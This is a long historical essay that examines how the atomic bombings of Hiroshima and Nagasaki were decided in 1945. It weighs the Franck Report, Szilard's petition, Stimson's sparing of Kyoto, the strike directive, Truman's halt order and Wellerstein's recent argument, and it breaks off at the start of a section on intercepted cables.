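The Franck Report argued that an agreement to ban atomic weapons would require trust, which the United States could lose by the way it revealed the bomb. If it secretly built an indiscriminate weapon and then suddenly dropped it on a city, other countries would be unlikely to believe it when it proposed a ban. The report pointed out that the country held large stocks of poison gas but did not use them, and that polls showed Americans opposed using gas even to end the Pacific war sooner. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan then rejected an ultimatum, the United States might still use the bomb against it, provided that the United Nations and the American public approved.

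The Franck Report also addressed readers who thought international control was hopeless. If they were right, an arms race was coming, and the United States should delay its start for as long as possible. Dropping the bomb would show every other government that it worked. The report accepted that a demonstration would do the same, and said that even a demonstration might be a mistake if the chances of agreement were slight.

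The Franck Report's forecast of how long the American lead would last holds up well. It said other countries might need three or four years to overcome the head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. But the report greatly underestimated the bomb's power. It expressed doubt that the first bombs would be powerful enough to break Japan's resistance, and predicted an explosion equal to 20,000 tons of TNT only in about ten years. The Nagasaki bomb reached that figure within nine weeks of the report. Groves and the Target Committee had also underestimated the bomb's power.

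Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give to Stimson, but an aide told him falsely that Stimson was out of town. Arthur Compton sent it on with a covering letter that urged Stimson to study it but raised two objections. He wrote that the report did not address the lives that would be lost in a longer war, and that without a military demonstration the world might not accept the sacrifices that lasting security required. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) discusses the Army's later censorship of the surviving copies in ink. Among other changes, the censor reduced the bomb's claimed destructiveness from a million times that of a rocket bomb to a thousand times. There is no sign that Truman saw the report.

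### The Scientific Panel's answer

On 16 June, the four members of the Scientific Panel answered a request from Stimson's office to comment on the first use of the weapon. Their reply, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), was little more than 300 words long and reported that the project's scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others wanted to use the bomb at once to save American lives, and thought that this would also improve the prospects for peace. The Panel was closer to the second group and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

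The Panel's other advice gets much less attention. It recommended that, before using the bomb, the United States tell the Soviet Union, France and China, as well as Britain, that the work was well advanced, and invite their suggestions on how to cooperate.

In their last paragraph the four physicists wrote that they had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. This admission was honest, but it undercut their main finding, because whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender was a political and military question. Oppenheimer told a government hearing in 1954 that they "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". They did not know whether Japan might surrender for other reasons or whether an invasion was inevitable.

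Stimson's advisers still treated the Panel's judgment as decisive. When the Interim Committee met on 21 June, it sided with the Panel against the Chicago scientists' proposal. It recommended to Stimson that the United States use the weapon at the earliest opportunity, without warning, and on a "dual target", which now meant a military installation or war plant next to homes or other buildings that a blast would easily damage. It followed the Panel only in part on informing allies, suggesting that Truman mention the weapon to Stalin at Potsdam. Harrison summarised the Chicago scientists' main arguments for Stimson on 26 June, after the committee had rejected them.

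### Bard changes his mind

Bard had joined in the unanimous recommendation of 1 June, but on 27 June he withdrew his support for part of it in a short memorandum. In *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb*, Bard (1945) wrote that he had felt ever since he joined the programme that Japan should have some warning, perhaps two or three days before the attack. His main reasons were America's position as a great humanitarian nation and its people's sense of fair play.

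Bard also suspected that the Japanese government was looking for a way to surrender. He suggested that American envoys meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the coast of China after the Potsdam conference. The envoys could explain the Soviet Union's position, give some information about the bomb, and pass on whatever assurances Truman was willing to offer about the emperor. Bard admitted that nobody in the country could judge the plan's chances with any confidence, but he wrote that "the only way to find out is to try it out."

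Bard's proposal was more practical than Franck's in one respect, because it used up no bomb and needed no international audience. It also combined a warning with terms, which the Interim Committee had not discussed together. Bard saw nothing in particular to lose by trying it. Stimson objected to any warning on the grounds that a bomb that then failed to explode would greatly damage the effort to obtain a surrender.

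Harrison forwarded the memorandum to Stimson on 28 June. Historians disagree about whether Bard also met Truman to make his case. Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that he did, and that Truman told him he had already examined the question of a warning thoroughly. Bernstein notes that Bard later denied the meeting and that the White House appointment logs support him, so it probably did not take place.

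### The Chicago poll and Szilard's petition

In early July, Szilard circulated a petition at the Chicago laboratory that appealed directly to Truman. In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, Szilard (1945) argued that the bomb had been a defence against the danger of an atomic attack on the United States, and that this danger had passed. He warned that a nation that set the precedent of using atomic energy for destruction might be responsible for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale", and asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. The petition collected 59 signatures, but Szilard rewrote it to attract more support instead of submitting it.

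Feelings were strong, so Arthur Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's new director, to find out what the scientists thought. On 12 July Daniels asked 150 of them to choose among five options.

| Option | Votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before making full use of the weapon | 69 |
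| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 |
| Make no military use of the bomb, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 |

Both sides can cite a majority from these figures. Of the 150 voters, 124 chose some kind of demonstration, and 131 chose options that allowed full use of the bomb. How to read the result depends largely on the most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", which the poll did not define. Some voters may have pictured an attack on a remote base, and others a first bomb on a real target followed by a pause. When Compton sent the results to Washington, he wrote that this option matched his own preference and, as far as he could judge, the view of most informed groups. He evidently saw no conflict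 with the Panel's report, which he had signed. But neither the committee's advice nor the orders to the bombers included a pause for Japan to reconsider.

Szilard's final petition, dated 17 July, was more moderate than his first. About 68 scientists signed it, including Walter Bartky, an assistant director of the laboratory, and Austin Brues, the head of its biology division. In the Nuclear Museum's text, they asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they asked him to consider the moral responsibilities involved when making his decision. The petition therefore left open the possibility of using the bomb, although people often remember it as a demand that he never do so.

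Truman was already in Germany when Szilard sent the petition through official channels, at Compton's request. Compton passed it and the poll results to the Army on 24 July. Groves did not send them to Stimson's office until 1 August, and officials there filed them, reasoning that the matter was settled and the president was abroad. Truman never saw the petition. The Truman Library's catalogued copy comes from the records of the Army's engineers, not the White House.

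### Could a demonstration have worked?

The objections raised at lunch on 31 May concerned an announced explosion over Japan, the only place where the Japanese could shoot down the aircraft or bring prisoners of war to the site. Neither danger applied to a desert or an uninhabited island outside Japanese control, which the Chicago scientists proposed less than two weeks later. Even over Japan, the risk to the aircraft was probably smaller than the committee feared. In late July American planes dropped leaflets naming cities they might bomb next, then returned and burned several of them.

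The fear of a dud was more serious. In June nobody had exploded an atomic bomb. The Trinity test on 16 July removed most of the doubt about the implosion design, and Groves had always thought the gun design too reliable to need a test. Stimson argued in 1947 that a test on a tower proved little about whether a bomb dropped from an aircraft would explode at a set height. This is a fair objection to a demonstration by air drop but a weaker one to repeating Trinity in front of witnesses, though the Japanese might then have doubted that the Americans could deliver the weapon. The Interim Committee gave its final advice before the test, and its members do not appear to have reopened the question after learning the result.

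Stimson also wrote, "We had no bombs to waste." On the timetable that Groves gave Truman in April, a demonstration would have used up one bomb and delayed an attack by perhaps a week or two. That delay would have been serious, since soldiers, prisoners and civilians were dying across Asia every day the war went on, but the United States would still have been able to use the weapon afterwards.

The best argument against a demonstration is that it probably would not have ended the war. Japan's leaders did not surrender in the three days after Hiroshima, though they knew the city had been destroyed, so an explosion over an empty island is unlikely to have persuaded them. This evidence came only after the bombing, but it supports the Panel's guess.

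The Panel's conclusion does not answer the Franck Report, which had not claimed that a demonstration would make Japan surrender. The Franck Report favoured one because it would put the United States in a better position to propose international control, and because other countries could then share responsibility for any attack that followed. The Panel judged the plan by whether it would end the war, and concluded that it would not. Its members mentioned the effect on later negotiations but did not explain why they discounted it. A demonstration that failed to move Japan would still have served as a warning, and the United States could then have bombed a city with a better claim to have tried something else first. The Franck Report was probably too hopeful that a demonstration would build enough trust to prevent an arms race, since by 1945 the Soviet Union already had its own atomic programme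 and spies at Los Alamos.

### What commanders said later

Writers who think the bombings were unnecessary often quote senior American officers who said the same, but nearly all of those statements date from after the war.

Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the Allied armies in Europe, wrote in his memoirs that he had told Stimson in July 1945 of his "grave misgivings". He said he had believed that Japan was already defeated and that dropping the bomb was unnecessary. Stimson's detailed diary does not record any such objection. The earliest evidence for Eisenhower's view, described by the History News Network, is the diary of an assistant to the American ambassador in Moscow. It records Eisenhower remarking at a social occasion, a few months after the bombings, that he had hoped the war might end without the bomb. The remark makes it unlikely that he invented his regret years later, but it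 does not show that he told anyone of his misgivings before Hiroshima.

Admiral William Leahy, Truman's military chief of staff, condemned the bomb in his 1950 memoir as a barbarous weapon that had given no material help against Japan. His recorded objection before Hiroshima was to the demand for unconditional surrender. At the White House on 18 June 1945, with Stimson present, he warned that insisting on it would only make the Japanese desperate and increase American losses. Truman remembered him objecting to the bomb too, but on the ground that it would never go off.

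Other commanders also questioned the need for the bomb after the war. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, later maintained that a blockade would have starved Japan into surrender, and General Henry Arnold of the Army Air Forces wrote that Japan had been close to collapse with or without the bomb. Yet at the meeting of 18 June King supported the invasion of Kyushu, and Arnold sent word that he agreed with the plan. LeMay told reporters in September 1945 that the war would have ended within two weeks without the bomb or Soviet entry into the war. These officers knew a great deal about the state of Japan, so their opinions are evidence about whether the bombs were needed. But no known document from before 6 August shows any of them telling Truman that using the bomb would be unnecessary or wrong, so their later statements are poor evidence about the advice he received.

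## What Truman himself decided

Truman made several decisions about the atomic bomb in July and August 1945, but no document from those months shows him deciding to bomb Hiroshima or Nagasaki. He agreed to spare Kyoto. He settled the wording and timing of the ultimatum to Japan, approved a press release, helped write a radio address and, on 10 August, stopped further atomic attacks. He let his subordinates carry out the two attacks under a plan he had known about since April. Historians have long argued over why he let the plan go ahead, and a book published in December 2025 has made them ask whether he understood it.

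### Kyoto

Kyoto headed the Target Committee's list but survived because Stimson refused to have it bombed. By Groves's account, Stimson told him so on 30 May, as soon as he heard which cities the committee had chosen. On 1 June Stimson told General Arnold that the air force must not bomb Kyoto without his permission. Groves considered Kyoto the richest target on the list and kept asking to bomb it. On 21 July, when Stimson was in Potsdam, Harrison cabled that the officers preparing the attack still wanted Kyoto as their first choice. Groves told a television interviewer in about 1963 that "Kyoto would have been the first city bombed" and that Stimson deserved a statue there. But Wellerstein points out in *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents* that Groves still regarded Stimson's decision as "interference".

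Stimson recorded a political reason for sparing Kyoto in his diary. On 24 July he told Truman that destroying the city would be a "wanton act", and that the resulting bitterness might turn the Japanese towards the Russians after the war. Stimson wanted a friendly Japan in case the Soviet Union moved into Manchuria. He wrote that Truman agreed "with the utmost emphasis". *Henry Stimson didn't go to Kyoto on his honeymoon* (Wellerstein, 2023) corrects the popular story that Stimson saved the city because he had spent his honeymoon there.

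Truman described the decision differently in his journal the next day. He wrote that he had told Stimson to aim the weapon at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and to spare women and children. However savage the Japanese were, Truman wrote, the United States could not drop such a bomb on the old capital, Kyoto, or the new one, Tokyo. He added that he and Stimson agreed, and that "the target will be a purely military one".

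None of the cities on the list fitted that description. Even at Hiroshima, soldiers made up fewer than one in ten of the casualties, according to *A "purely military" target?* (Wellerstein, 2018). Stimson had argued for sparing one of several cities for long-term strategic reasons, but Truman wrote as though the two men had agreed to spare civilians.

Truman's one recorded intervention in the choice of targets protected the people of Kyoto but did not reduce the number of cities at risk. Nagasaki joined the list only in the last days, after Kyoto came off it, so the same decision put the people of Nagasaki in danger.

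### The ultimatum

At the same meeting on 24 July, Stimson showed Truman a telegram from Harrison with the dates when bombs would be ready. According to Stimson, Truman was "highly delighted" and said the telegram gave him his cue for the warning to Japan. The Potsdam Declaration followed two days later.

Stimson also asked Truman to keep a passage in the declaration assuring the Japanese that their dynasty could continue. Truman left it out, as Byrnes wanted, but told Stimson that he could give the assurance later through diplomatic channels. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, whom Burr cites, argues that Truman knew Japan would refuse without such a promise and needed the refusal to justify using the bomb. Truman's journal supports the claim that he expected a refusal. He wrote that he was sure the Japanese would not surrender, "but we will have given them the chance". The claim that he needed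 the refusal is a guess about his motives. He could have written the same words because he thought the warning was worth giving even though it would probably fail.

Truman had a real choice about the emperor. His advisers disagreed and asked him to decide, and he did. Nobody asked him in the same way to decide whether to use the bomb.

### The strike directive

The order authorising the attacks originated with the air force's top commanders, who asked Marshall for formal authorisation, apparently because they did not want to take responsibility for the first atomic attack on a city. According to the cables Burr traces, Marshall, who was in Potsdam, asked General Handy in Washington on 22 July to prepare a directive. Groves wrote the draft, which Handy sent to Potsdam on 24 July. The next day Marshall replied that Stimson had approved it, and Handy signed.

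The directive ordered General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific, to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed the crew to aim by sight. One sentence covered all later bombs: "Additional bombs will be delivered" on the same targets "as soon as made ready by the project staff". The directive set no limit on their number and did not require anyone to ask Truman again. Under this order, which Groves had drafted, the pace of atomic bombing depended on how fast his own staff could work. He expected to have more than ten bombs by the end of November.

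The order says that Stimson and Marshall approved it. It mentions the president only once, in a paragraph that allows only him and Stimson to release information about the weapon's use. Most historians have assumed that somebody showed the order to Truman, since all three men were in Potsdam, but Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had seen no evidence from the time that Truman ever saw it. He thinks Stimson and Marshall would not necessarily have assumed that Truman wanted or needed to see it. A conversation about the order could easily have gone unrecorded. But Stimson dictated his diary most nights, and his entry for 24 July covers Kyoto, the bomb schedule, the emperor and even the size of Stalin's head. The entry does not mention the order, which is some evidence that he did not discuss it with Truman.

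The "additional bombs" clause made the second attack automatic. Commanders in the Pacific brought it forward by two days to avoid bad weather. On 9 August the crew set out for Kokura, could not bomb it, and flew on to Nagasaki. Nobody in Washington chose the day or the city. Bernstein and the historian Martin Sherwin have argued that senior officials in Washington could have avoided the attack on Nagasaki if they had kept tight control instead of leaving the matter to Groves.

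### The announcements

Truman approved one atomic document in his own hand, a press release, and people have sometimes mistaken his note for the order to attack. On 30 July Stimson cabled that the work was moving so fast that the press release had to be ready by 1 August. Truman replied in pencil: "Release when ready but not sooner than August 2".

Truman did not write the release either. Arthur Page, a vice president of AT&T and an old friend of Stimson's, wrote most of it at the Interim Committee's request. According to Wellerstein, Truman saw the final version and changed nothing. The release called Hiroshima "an important Japanese Army base" and never indicated that it was a city.

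The radio address of 9 August, mainly a report on the Potsdam conference, is better evidence of what Truman thought because he worked on it himself. He wrote the first draft on the ship home and, by his own account, rewrote it four times after discussing it with Byrnes, Leahy and others. Five undated drafts survive in the papers of his speechwriter, Samuel Rosenman. Wellerstein estimated their dates from their contents.

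| Version | Clue to its date | What it says about Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Written on the voyage home, probably before the attack | Nothing, but someone has added by hand "Why we dropped bomb on Hiroshima" |
| Second draft | After 6 August | "purely a military base", chosen to spare women, children and "innocent civilians" |
| Third draft | Mentions the Soviet declaration of war | Still "purely a military base" |
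| Fifth draft | Borrows from a paragraph that a State Department official sent on 8 August | Still "purely", with a new passage justifying the bomb |
| Address as delivered | Evening of 9 August | "a military base", chosen to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible" |

The word "purely" disappeared some time after 8 August. That morning Stimson showed Truman an aerial photograph of the damage, and Truman spoke of the "terrible responsibility" he carried. American newspapers were reporting that the bomb had destroyed 60 per cent of the city. The *Boston Globe* of 9 August reported 200,000 dead, which was too high.

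### The halt

On 10 August Groves told Marshall that the next bomb was ahead of schedule. He could ship its plutonium core to the Pacific within days, and the air force could use it within about a week. Marshall replied that no one was to use it without Truman's express authority. That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman did so because he found the idea of wiping out another 100,000 people "too horrible" and did not like killing "all those kids".

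The order reversed the strike directive, under which atomic attacks would continue unless somebody intervened. After 10 August, any further attack required Truman's order. The belief that the United States had run out of bombs after Nagasaki is a myth (National Geographic, 2020), so the order had practical force. Groves later tried to take credit for the halt, but in August 1945 he was doing all he could to get the next bomb ready.

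Truman may have had more than one reason. Japan's offer to surrender had reached Washington that same morning, and a third bomb might have wrecked the negotiations. His horror also did not extend to every kind of bombing, since hundreds of B-29s attacked Japan again on 14 August. Still, waiting for Japan's answer would have been an acceptable reason to give the cabinet, but according to Wallace, Truman talked about children instead.

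### Why he let the attacks go ahead

The oldest explanation is Truman's own, that he wanted to end the war quickly and save American lives. Historians who defend it include Robert James Maddox and Wilson Miscamble. According to Gewen's *Can It Have Been Right?*, Miscamble, who is also a priest, holds that there was no viable alternative. On this view, "Truman's decision" is an accurate name, because Truman understood his options and chose one, and he deserves whatever credit or blame is due.

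There is good evidence for the motive. On 18 June Truman went through the invasion plans with his commanders and heard a range of casualty estimates. Critics say that after the war he exaggerated the expected losses, and the figures he gave were certainly higher than those he heard that day. Marshall expected casualties in the first month on Kyushu to be no higher than in the battle for the Philippine island of Luzon, about 31,000 dead, wounded and missing. But History News Network's *Why Another Book on Hiroshima?* cites research by D. M. Giangreco showing that estimates as high as Truman's, or higher, were common among senior officials, and that at least some of these estimates went to the president.

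The evidence for a choice between the bomb and an invasion is much thinner. The Americans were preparing for both. Truman could not know whether atomic bombs would end the war, and no document from the time shows anyone telling him how many men would die with and without the bomb. When he wrote to his wife from Potsdam on 18 July, "think of the kids who won't be killed", he was pleased about Stalin's promise to enter the war and did not mention the bomb. He plainly cared about saving lives, but that does not show that he decided to use the bomb to save them.

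Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that Truman used the bomb mainly to impress the Soviet Union, and that he put off meeting Stalin until the Americans had tested it. Truman did tell a former ambassador in May that he wanted to delay the conference until July so that the bomb could be tested first. Stimson wrote of the bomb that month as a "master card" in dealing with Moscow. After Truman read the report of the Trinity test, Churchill thought him "a changed man" who stood up to the Russians.

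Truman's Potsdam journal and letters, published in the 1980s, contain evidence for both sides of the dispute. Walker, in *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, a survey of the scholarship, finds them fascinating but contradictory. After meeting Stalin, Truman wrote that the Soviets would enter the war on 15 August, and "Fini Japs when that comes about". This suggests that he thought he could win without the bomb. He also told his wife that he had got what he came for, which suggests that he did not want to keep the Soviets out. Yet on the same day he wrote in his journal that Japan would fold before Russia came in, once "Manhattan" (the atomic bomb) appeared over its homeland. Walker argues that Truman and his advisers changed their minds soon afterwards, when they learned how powerful the atomic test had been and decided that Soviet help was neither necessary nor desirable.

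Few historians have accepted all of Alperovitz's case. Maddox checked the book's footnotes and called it "creative writing". Sherwin found no sign of an elaborately planned showdown with Moscow. Bernstein concluded that American leaders used the bomb primarily to end the war, and saw any diplomatic advantage over the Soviets as a "bonus". But Walker credits Alperovitz with changing the debate. Before 1965 few scholars took political motives seriously, and afterwards most agreed that they had played some part.

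The Kyoto conversation is relevant to this dispute because Stimson's argument for sparing the city concerned the Soviet Union, and Truman emphatically agreed with it. Relations with Moscow were therefore a factor in the one targeting question that reached him. But they helped to save Kyoto, which does little to explain why he allowed the attacks on other cities.

If Alperovitz is right, the decision was even more Truman's own than Miscamble supposes, because Truman passed over other ways to end the war for reasons he kept from the public. Alperovitz and Sherwin both say that Truman made "a real decision" by choosing "between various forms of diplomacy and warfare" (quoted in Burr). Alperovitz finds support in notes that an aide to Byrnes made on 3 August, during the voyage home. They record a discussion of Japan's attempt to get Soviet help in ending the war. Richard Frank, a historian of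 the campaign, thinks the same notes show that Truman knew of the approach but had no idea what lay behind it.

Bernstein thinks both camps look for a moment of choice that never occurred. Truman inherited from Roosevelt the assumption that the United States would use the bomb when it was ready, and he "never questioned" it. Robert S. Norris, Groves's biographer, writes that Truman's decision "was a decision not to override previous plans". Bernstein examined five alternatives, including a demonstration, softer surrender terms and waiting for the Soviets to enter the war, and concluded that each had seemed less desirable, less feasible or riskier to American leaders than the bomb. They did not want to avoid using the bomb, so they had no reason to look hard for an alternative.

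This account fits the documents best. It explains why the April papers contain no request for a decision, why the committees spent their time on methods, and why the strike order could go out without Truman's recorded approval. It is also compatible with much of the other accounts, since Truman could have left the plan alone because he expected it to save lives and also been pleased that it would impress Stalin.

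"Truman's decision" is still a fair, if loose, name for it. Truman knew the attacks were coming and had the power to stop them, so as president he was accountable for letting them proceed. But the phrase suggests that he created the plan, when Roosevelt, Stimson, Marshall and Groves had already decided much of it.

### Did Truman know that Hiroshima was a city?

Bernstein and Norris assume that Truman broadly understood the plan he left alone. Wellerstein disputes this in his book *The Most Awful Responsibility*, published in December 2025, and lists his main claims in *What You May Not Know About Truman*. He thinks Truman more likely than not believed that Hiroshima was a military base, and learned otherwise only on 8 August. He also claims that Truman did not realise a second bomb would be ready within days of the first, and had no warning of the attack on Nagasaki. In Wellerstein's view,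 the halt of 10 August was Truman's first major decision about the bomb made with a proper understanding of the facts.

On this account, the misunderstanding began with Kyoto. Stimson wanted Truman's support, so he played up the contrast between a cultural centre and a military target, and Truman took it literally. Wellerstein does not think Stimson meant to mislead him. Truman's journal entry of 25 July would then record what he sincerely believed. Bernstein and Frank had earlier read the same entry as a sign that Truman either did not grasp the bomb's power or was deceiving himself.

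Wellerstein's best support comes from the drafts of the radio address, which Truman was helping to write. The second draft repeats two distinctive phrases from the journal, about women and children and a "purely" military target. Stimson's notes of his briefings never record him telling Truman that the bomb would kill civilians. Before the attacks, officials gave Truman a sample announcement that named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base". Wellerstein uses this detail in the book to show how the paperwork could mislead Truman.

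Some evidence suggests Truman understood that the target would be a city. In April he read Stimson's warning that a single bomb could destroy a whole city. On 6 June Stimson told him he feared the air force would bomb Japan so thoroughly that the new weapon would lack "a fair background to show its strength". Truman laughed and said he understood. Only a largely undamaged city could provide that background. His reply is hard to explain if he pictured the target as an isolated base, although the Kyoto conversation seven weeks later may have changed his idea of the target.

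The journal may also be an unreliable record of what Truman decided. He did not usually keep a diary, and Wellerstein suggests that he may have kept this one as raw material for later statements, which would explain why its phrases reappear in the radio address. If so, he had a reason to record the decision he wished he had made.

Truman had seen the photograph by the time he delivered the address on the evening of 9 August, so on Wellerstein's own timetable he knew the truth. He still told the country that Hiroshima was a military base, chosen to avoid killing civilians as far as possible. Similar wording in the earlier drafts therefore does not prove that he was ignorant when they were written. The removal of "purely" does not settle what he had believed either, because any competent speechwriter would have cut the word once newspapers had reported that most of the city was gone.

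A letter that Truman sent to Senator Richard Russell, dated 9 August, the day after he saw the photograph, raises the same difficulty. He wrote that he regretted "the necessity of wiping out whole populations" and would not do it until it was absolutely necessary. Wellerstein takes this to mean that Truman thought he had not yet done it. Either Truman had written the letter earlier, or he could write about the destruction of cities as still to come when he knew that it had begun.

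Wellerstein does not claim to have proved his case. In 2018 he asked whether the drafts were conclusive and answered, "Not at all!" The likeliest conclusion is weaker than his. Truman probably knew in a general way that people lived in Hiroshima, had never asked how many, and accepted the word "military" because it made the matter easier. That is close to what Bernstein and Frank call self-deception. It is also consistent with Wellerstein's most persuasive point, that the photograph and the casualty reports shocked Truman.

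### Did he expect a second bomb?

Wellerstein's argument is stronger for Nagasaki. The telegram Truman saw on 24 July gave dates of about 6 August for the first bomb "of tested type" (the plutonium bomb) and about 24 August for the second. It left out the uranium bomb, which would be ready at almost the same time as the first plutonium bomb and which the Americans dropped on Hiroshima. A reader who missed the words "of tested type" would have expected one bomb in early August and no other for more than two weeks. Truman could have worked out the truth by comparing the telegram with the timetable in Groves's April paper, which listed both kinds of bomb, but he had no particular reason to go back to it.

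Truman certainly expected more bombs at some point. The press release he approved threatened Japan with "a rain of ruin from the air", and from the second draft onwards his radio address called Hiroshima only a warning of things to come. These texts rule out the claim, which *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* attributes to the book, that Truman probably did not understand that there would be additional bombs at all. Wellerstein's own list makes a narrower claim, that Truman did not know how soon the next one would come. The address fits this claim, since Truman broadcast it hours after the attack on Nagasaki but still described the bombing of Japan's war industries as something that would happen if Japan did not surrender.

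### The reception of Wellerstein's account

Reviewers in 2026 mostly welcomed the book. Wellerstein's selection, *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Reviews*, is naturally favourable, and includes *The Economist* calling the book "startling" and praise from Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy. Ross describes the argument about 1945 as the book's most original and most provocative, but complains that the chapters on the later 1940s move too quickly. In *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder, a former CIA officer, finds "a strong case" that Truman thought he was protecting civilians. He borrows a phrase from a political scientist's study of the hydrogen bomb to say that Truman was "deciding without actually choosing". Neither Ross nor Lauder tests the claim about Hiroshima against Stimson's April memorandum or the conversation of 6 June.

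The Truman Library Institute's *2026 Truman Book Award Winner Revisits Truman and the Bomb* (2026) announced the book's prize in May and said the book found that Truman "played a role—but not the central role". Engelsberg Ideas' *Truman's impossible atomic calculus* (2026), a review that September of another new history of the bombings, still presents the older view that Truman himself took "the fateful decision".

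Wellerstein's reading undermines that phrase more than Bernstein's does. If he is right, Truman consented to an attack on a military base, but the Army attacked a city. The order was still valid, because his subordinates had his authority to act. But people value having an elected president in charge partly because he is supposed to bring his own judgment to such an order, and Truman would have been judging an attack that was not going to happen. He would still bear some blame, because Stimson, Marshall or Groves could quickly have told him what kind of place Hiroshima was, and there is no record that he asked.

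### Tokyo, 14 August

Four days after the halt, Truman was ready to consider another atomic attack. Around midday on 14 August, with no official reply from Japan, he met John Balfour, the minister at the British embassy. Balfour reported to London that Truman had said sadly that he had "no alternative" but to order an atomic attack on Tokyo. The National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) adds that Truman may not have known that the next bomb was about a week away. It also says the attack would have been gratuitous, because the fire raid of March had already destroyed the centre of the city. Japan's surrender arrived a few hours after the meeting.

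The telegram is one diplomat's report of one remark, and Truman may have been thinking aloud or expecting the British to pass on a threat. Taken at face value, it counts against the view that the halt was a lasting moral conversion. In July Truman had written that the United States could not drop the bomb on Kyoto, the old capital, or Tokyo, the new one. Now he was talking about dropping it on Tokyo, which was clearly not a military base. His horror at killing another 100,000 people was evidently real but not absolute, and it might have given way if Japan had held out for another week.

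By 14 August Truman had seen the photograph and read the casualty reports, so the telegram does not show that he understood the target in July. It does support Wellerstein on the question of control, because Truman spoke of ordering the attack on Tokyo himself. Nobody had needed him to order the attacks on Hiroshima or Nagasaki, so a bomb on Tokyo would have been fully his decision in a way that those were not.

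## Whether the bombs ended the war and what else might have

Truman maintained for the rest of his life that the bombs ended the war and spared American troops an invasion of Japan. Most defences of the bombings depend on that claim. To test it, historians have to estimate the casualties of an invasion that never took place, judge whether Japan would have surrendered without one, and work out what persuaded Japan's leaders to surrender in the second week of August 1945.

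### The meeting of 18 June

The night before Truman met his commanders at the White House, he wrote in his diary that he had to choose whether to invade Japan or "bomb and blockade", and called this his "hardest decision to date". American Heritage's *The Biggest Decision*, an article defending the bombings, quotes the entry and describes the meeting in detail.

Marshall spoke for the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the two Pacific commanders, General Douglas MacArthur and Admiral Chester Nimitz. They all backed the landing on Kyushu planned for 1 November. Holding part of the island would make the blockade and the bombing more effective and provide a base for the landing on Honshu. Marshall warned that if the Kyushu landing was postponed, bad weather might delay it for up to six months.

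Leahy had asked in advance for casualty estimates. Marshall thought it wrong to give a total because the Pacific campaigns had varied so much. He offered only his comparison with Luzon for the first thirty days. Leahy expected losses at the higher Okinawa rate, and King guessed they would fall between the two. Truman told them to go ahead with the invasion of Kyushu.

Just before the meeting ended, McCloy suggested another way to end the war, but accounts of what he said differ. American Heritage says he proposed warning Japan about atomic weapons, but the idea was not pursued because the first test was still a month away. By McCloy's own later account, which Burr summarises, he wanted to offer Japan a constitutional monarchy first and reveal the bomb only if that failed. He recalled that Truman was interested but that Byrnes blocked the idea. Marshall's biographer has McCloy asking, "Why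 not use the bomb?" The official minutes mention only "certain other matters", so they do not show which version is right.

### What the casualty forecasts counted

People who argue about the invasion often compare figures that measure different things. Some figures are for deaths and others are for casualties, which also include the wounded and missing. Some cover one month on one island, and others cover the whole campaign. Scott (2026), in *We Must Remember Nagasaki*, cites the largest wartime figure, a Pentagon estimate of 1.7 to 4 million American casualties.

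| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| 31,000 | Marshall, 18 June 1945 | Killed, wounded and missing in the first thirty days on Kyushu |
| 193,500 | Joint War Plans Committee, June 1945 | 40,000 dead, 150,000 wounded and 3,500 missing on Kyushu and then Honshu |
| 394,859 | Medical planners, 31 July 1945 | Battle and non-battle casualties on Kyushu alone, leaving out men killed outright |
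| 1.7 to 4 million | Pentagon estimate, July 1945 | All American casualties in conquering Japan |
| Over 1 million | Stimson, 1947 | American casualties |
| 500,000 | Truman's memoirs, 1955 | American lives |

Truman's figure of half a million dead is more than twelve times the planning committee's estimate of 40,000. Stimson's figure was a million casualties. If about a fifth of them died, as the committee expected, that would mean roughly 200,000 dead, less than half of Truman's figure.

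The committee's forecast, which it called "only an educated guess", never reached Truman because senior officers removed it before the meeting. Army planners could also scorn high estimates. In early June, General George Lincoln derided former president Herbert Hoover's estimate of 500,000. Even so, estimates like Truman's later figure were circulating in Washington.

By August even the committee's forecast was out of date. Marshall's figure had assumed about 350,000 Japanese defenders on Kyushu. Intercepted military messages, code-named Ultra, showed new units arriving almost daily, and by 6 August the Americans estimated that there were 560,000 troops in the south of the island. The true number was closer to 900,000. MacArthur's intelligence staff warned that the attackers might soon no longer outnumber the defenders, which was "not the recipe for victory". Even after Hiroshima, Marshall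 asked MacArthur to consider landing somewhere else.

The build-up means that an invasion would probably have caused far more casualties than the June forecasts suggested, but it also made an invasion less likely. Bernstein and Frank both argue that American planners were so worried by early August that they were reconsidering the whole operation. In any case, the landing was twelve weeks away when the first bomb fell. The immediate alternative to the bombs was a further period of blockade and air raids, during which something else might have ended the war.

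### What the intercepted cables showed

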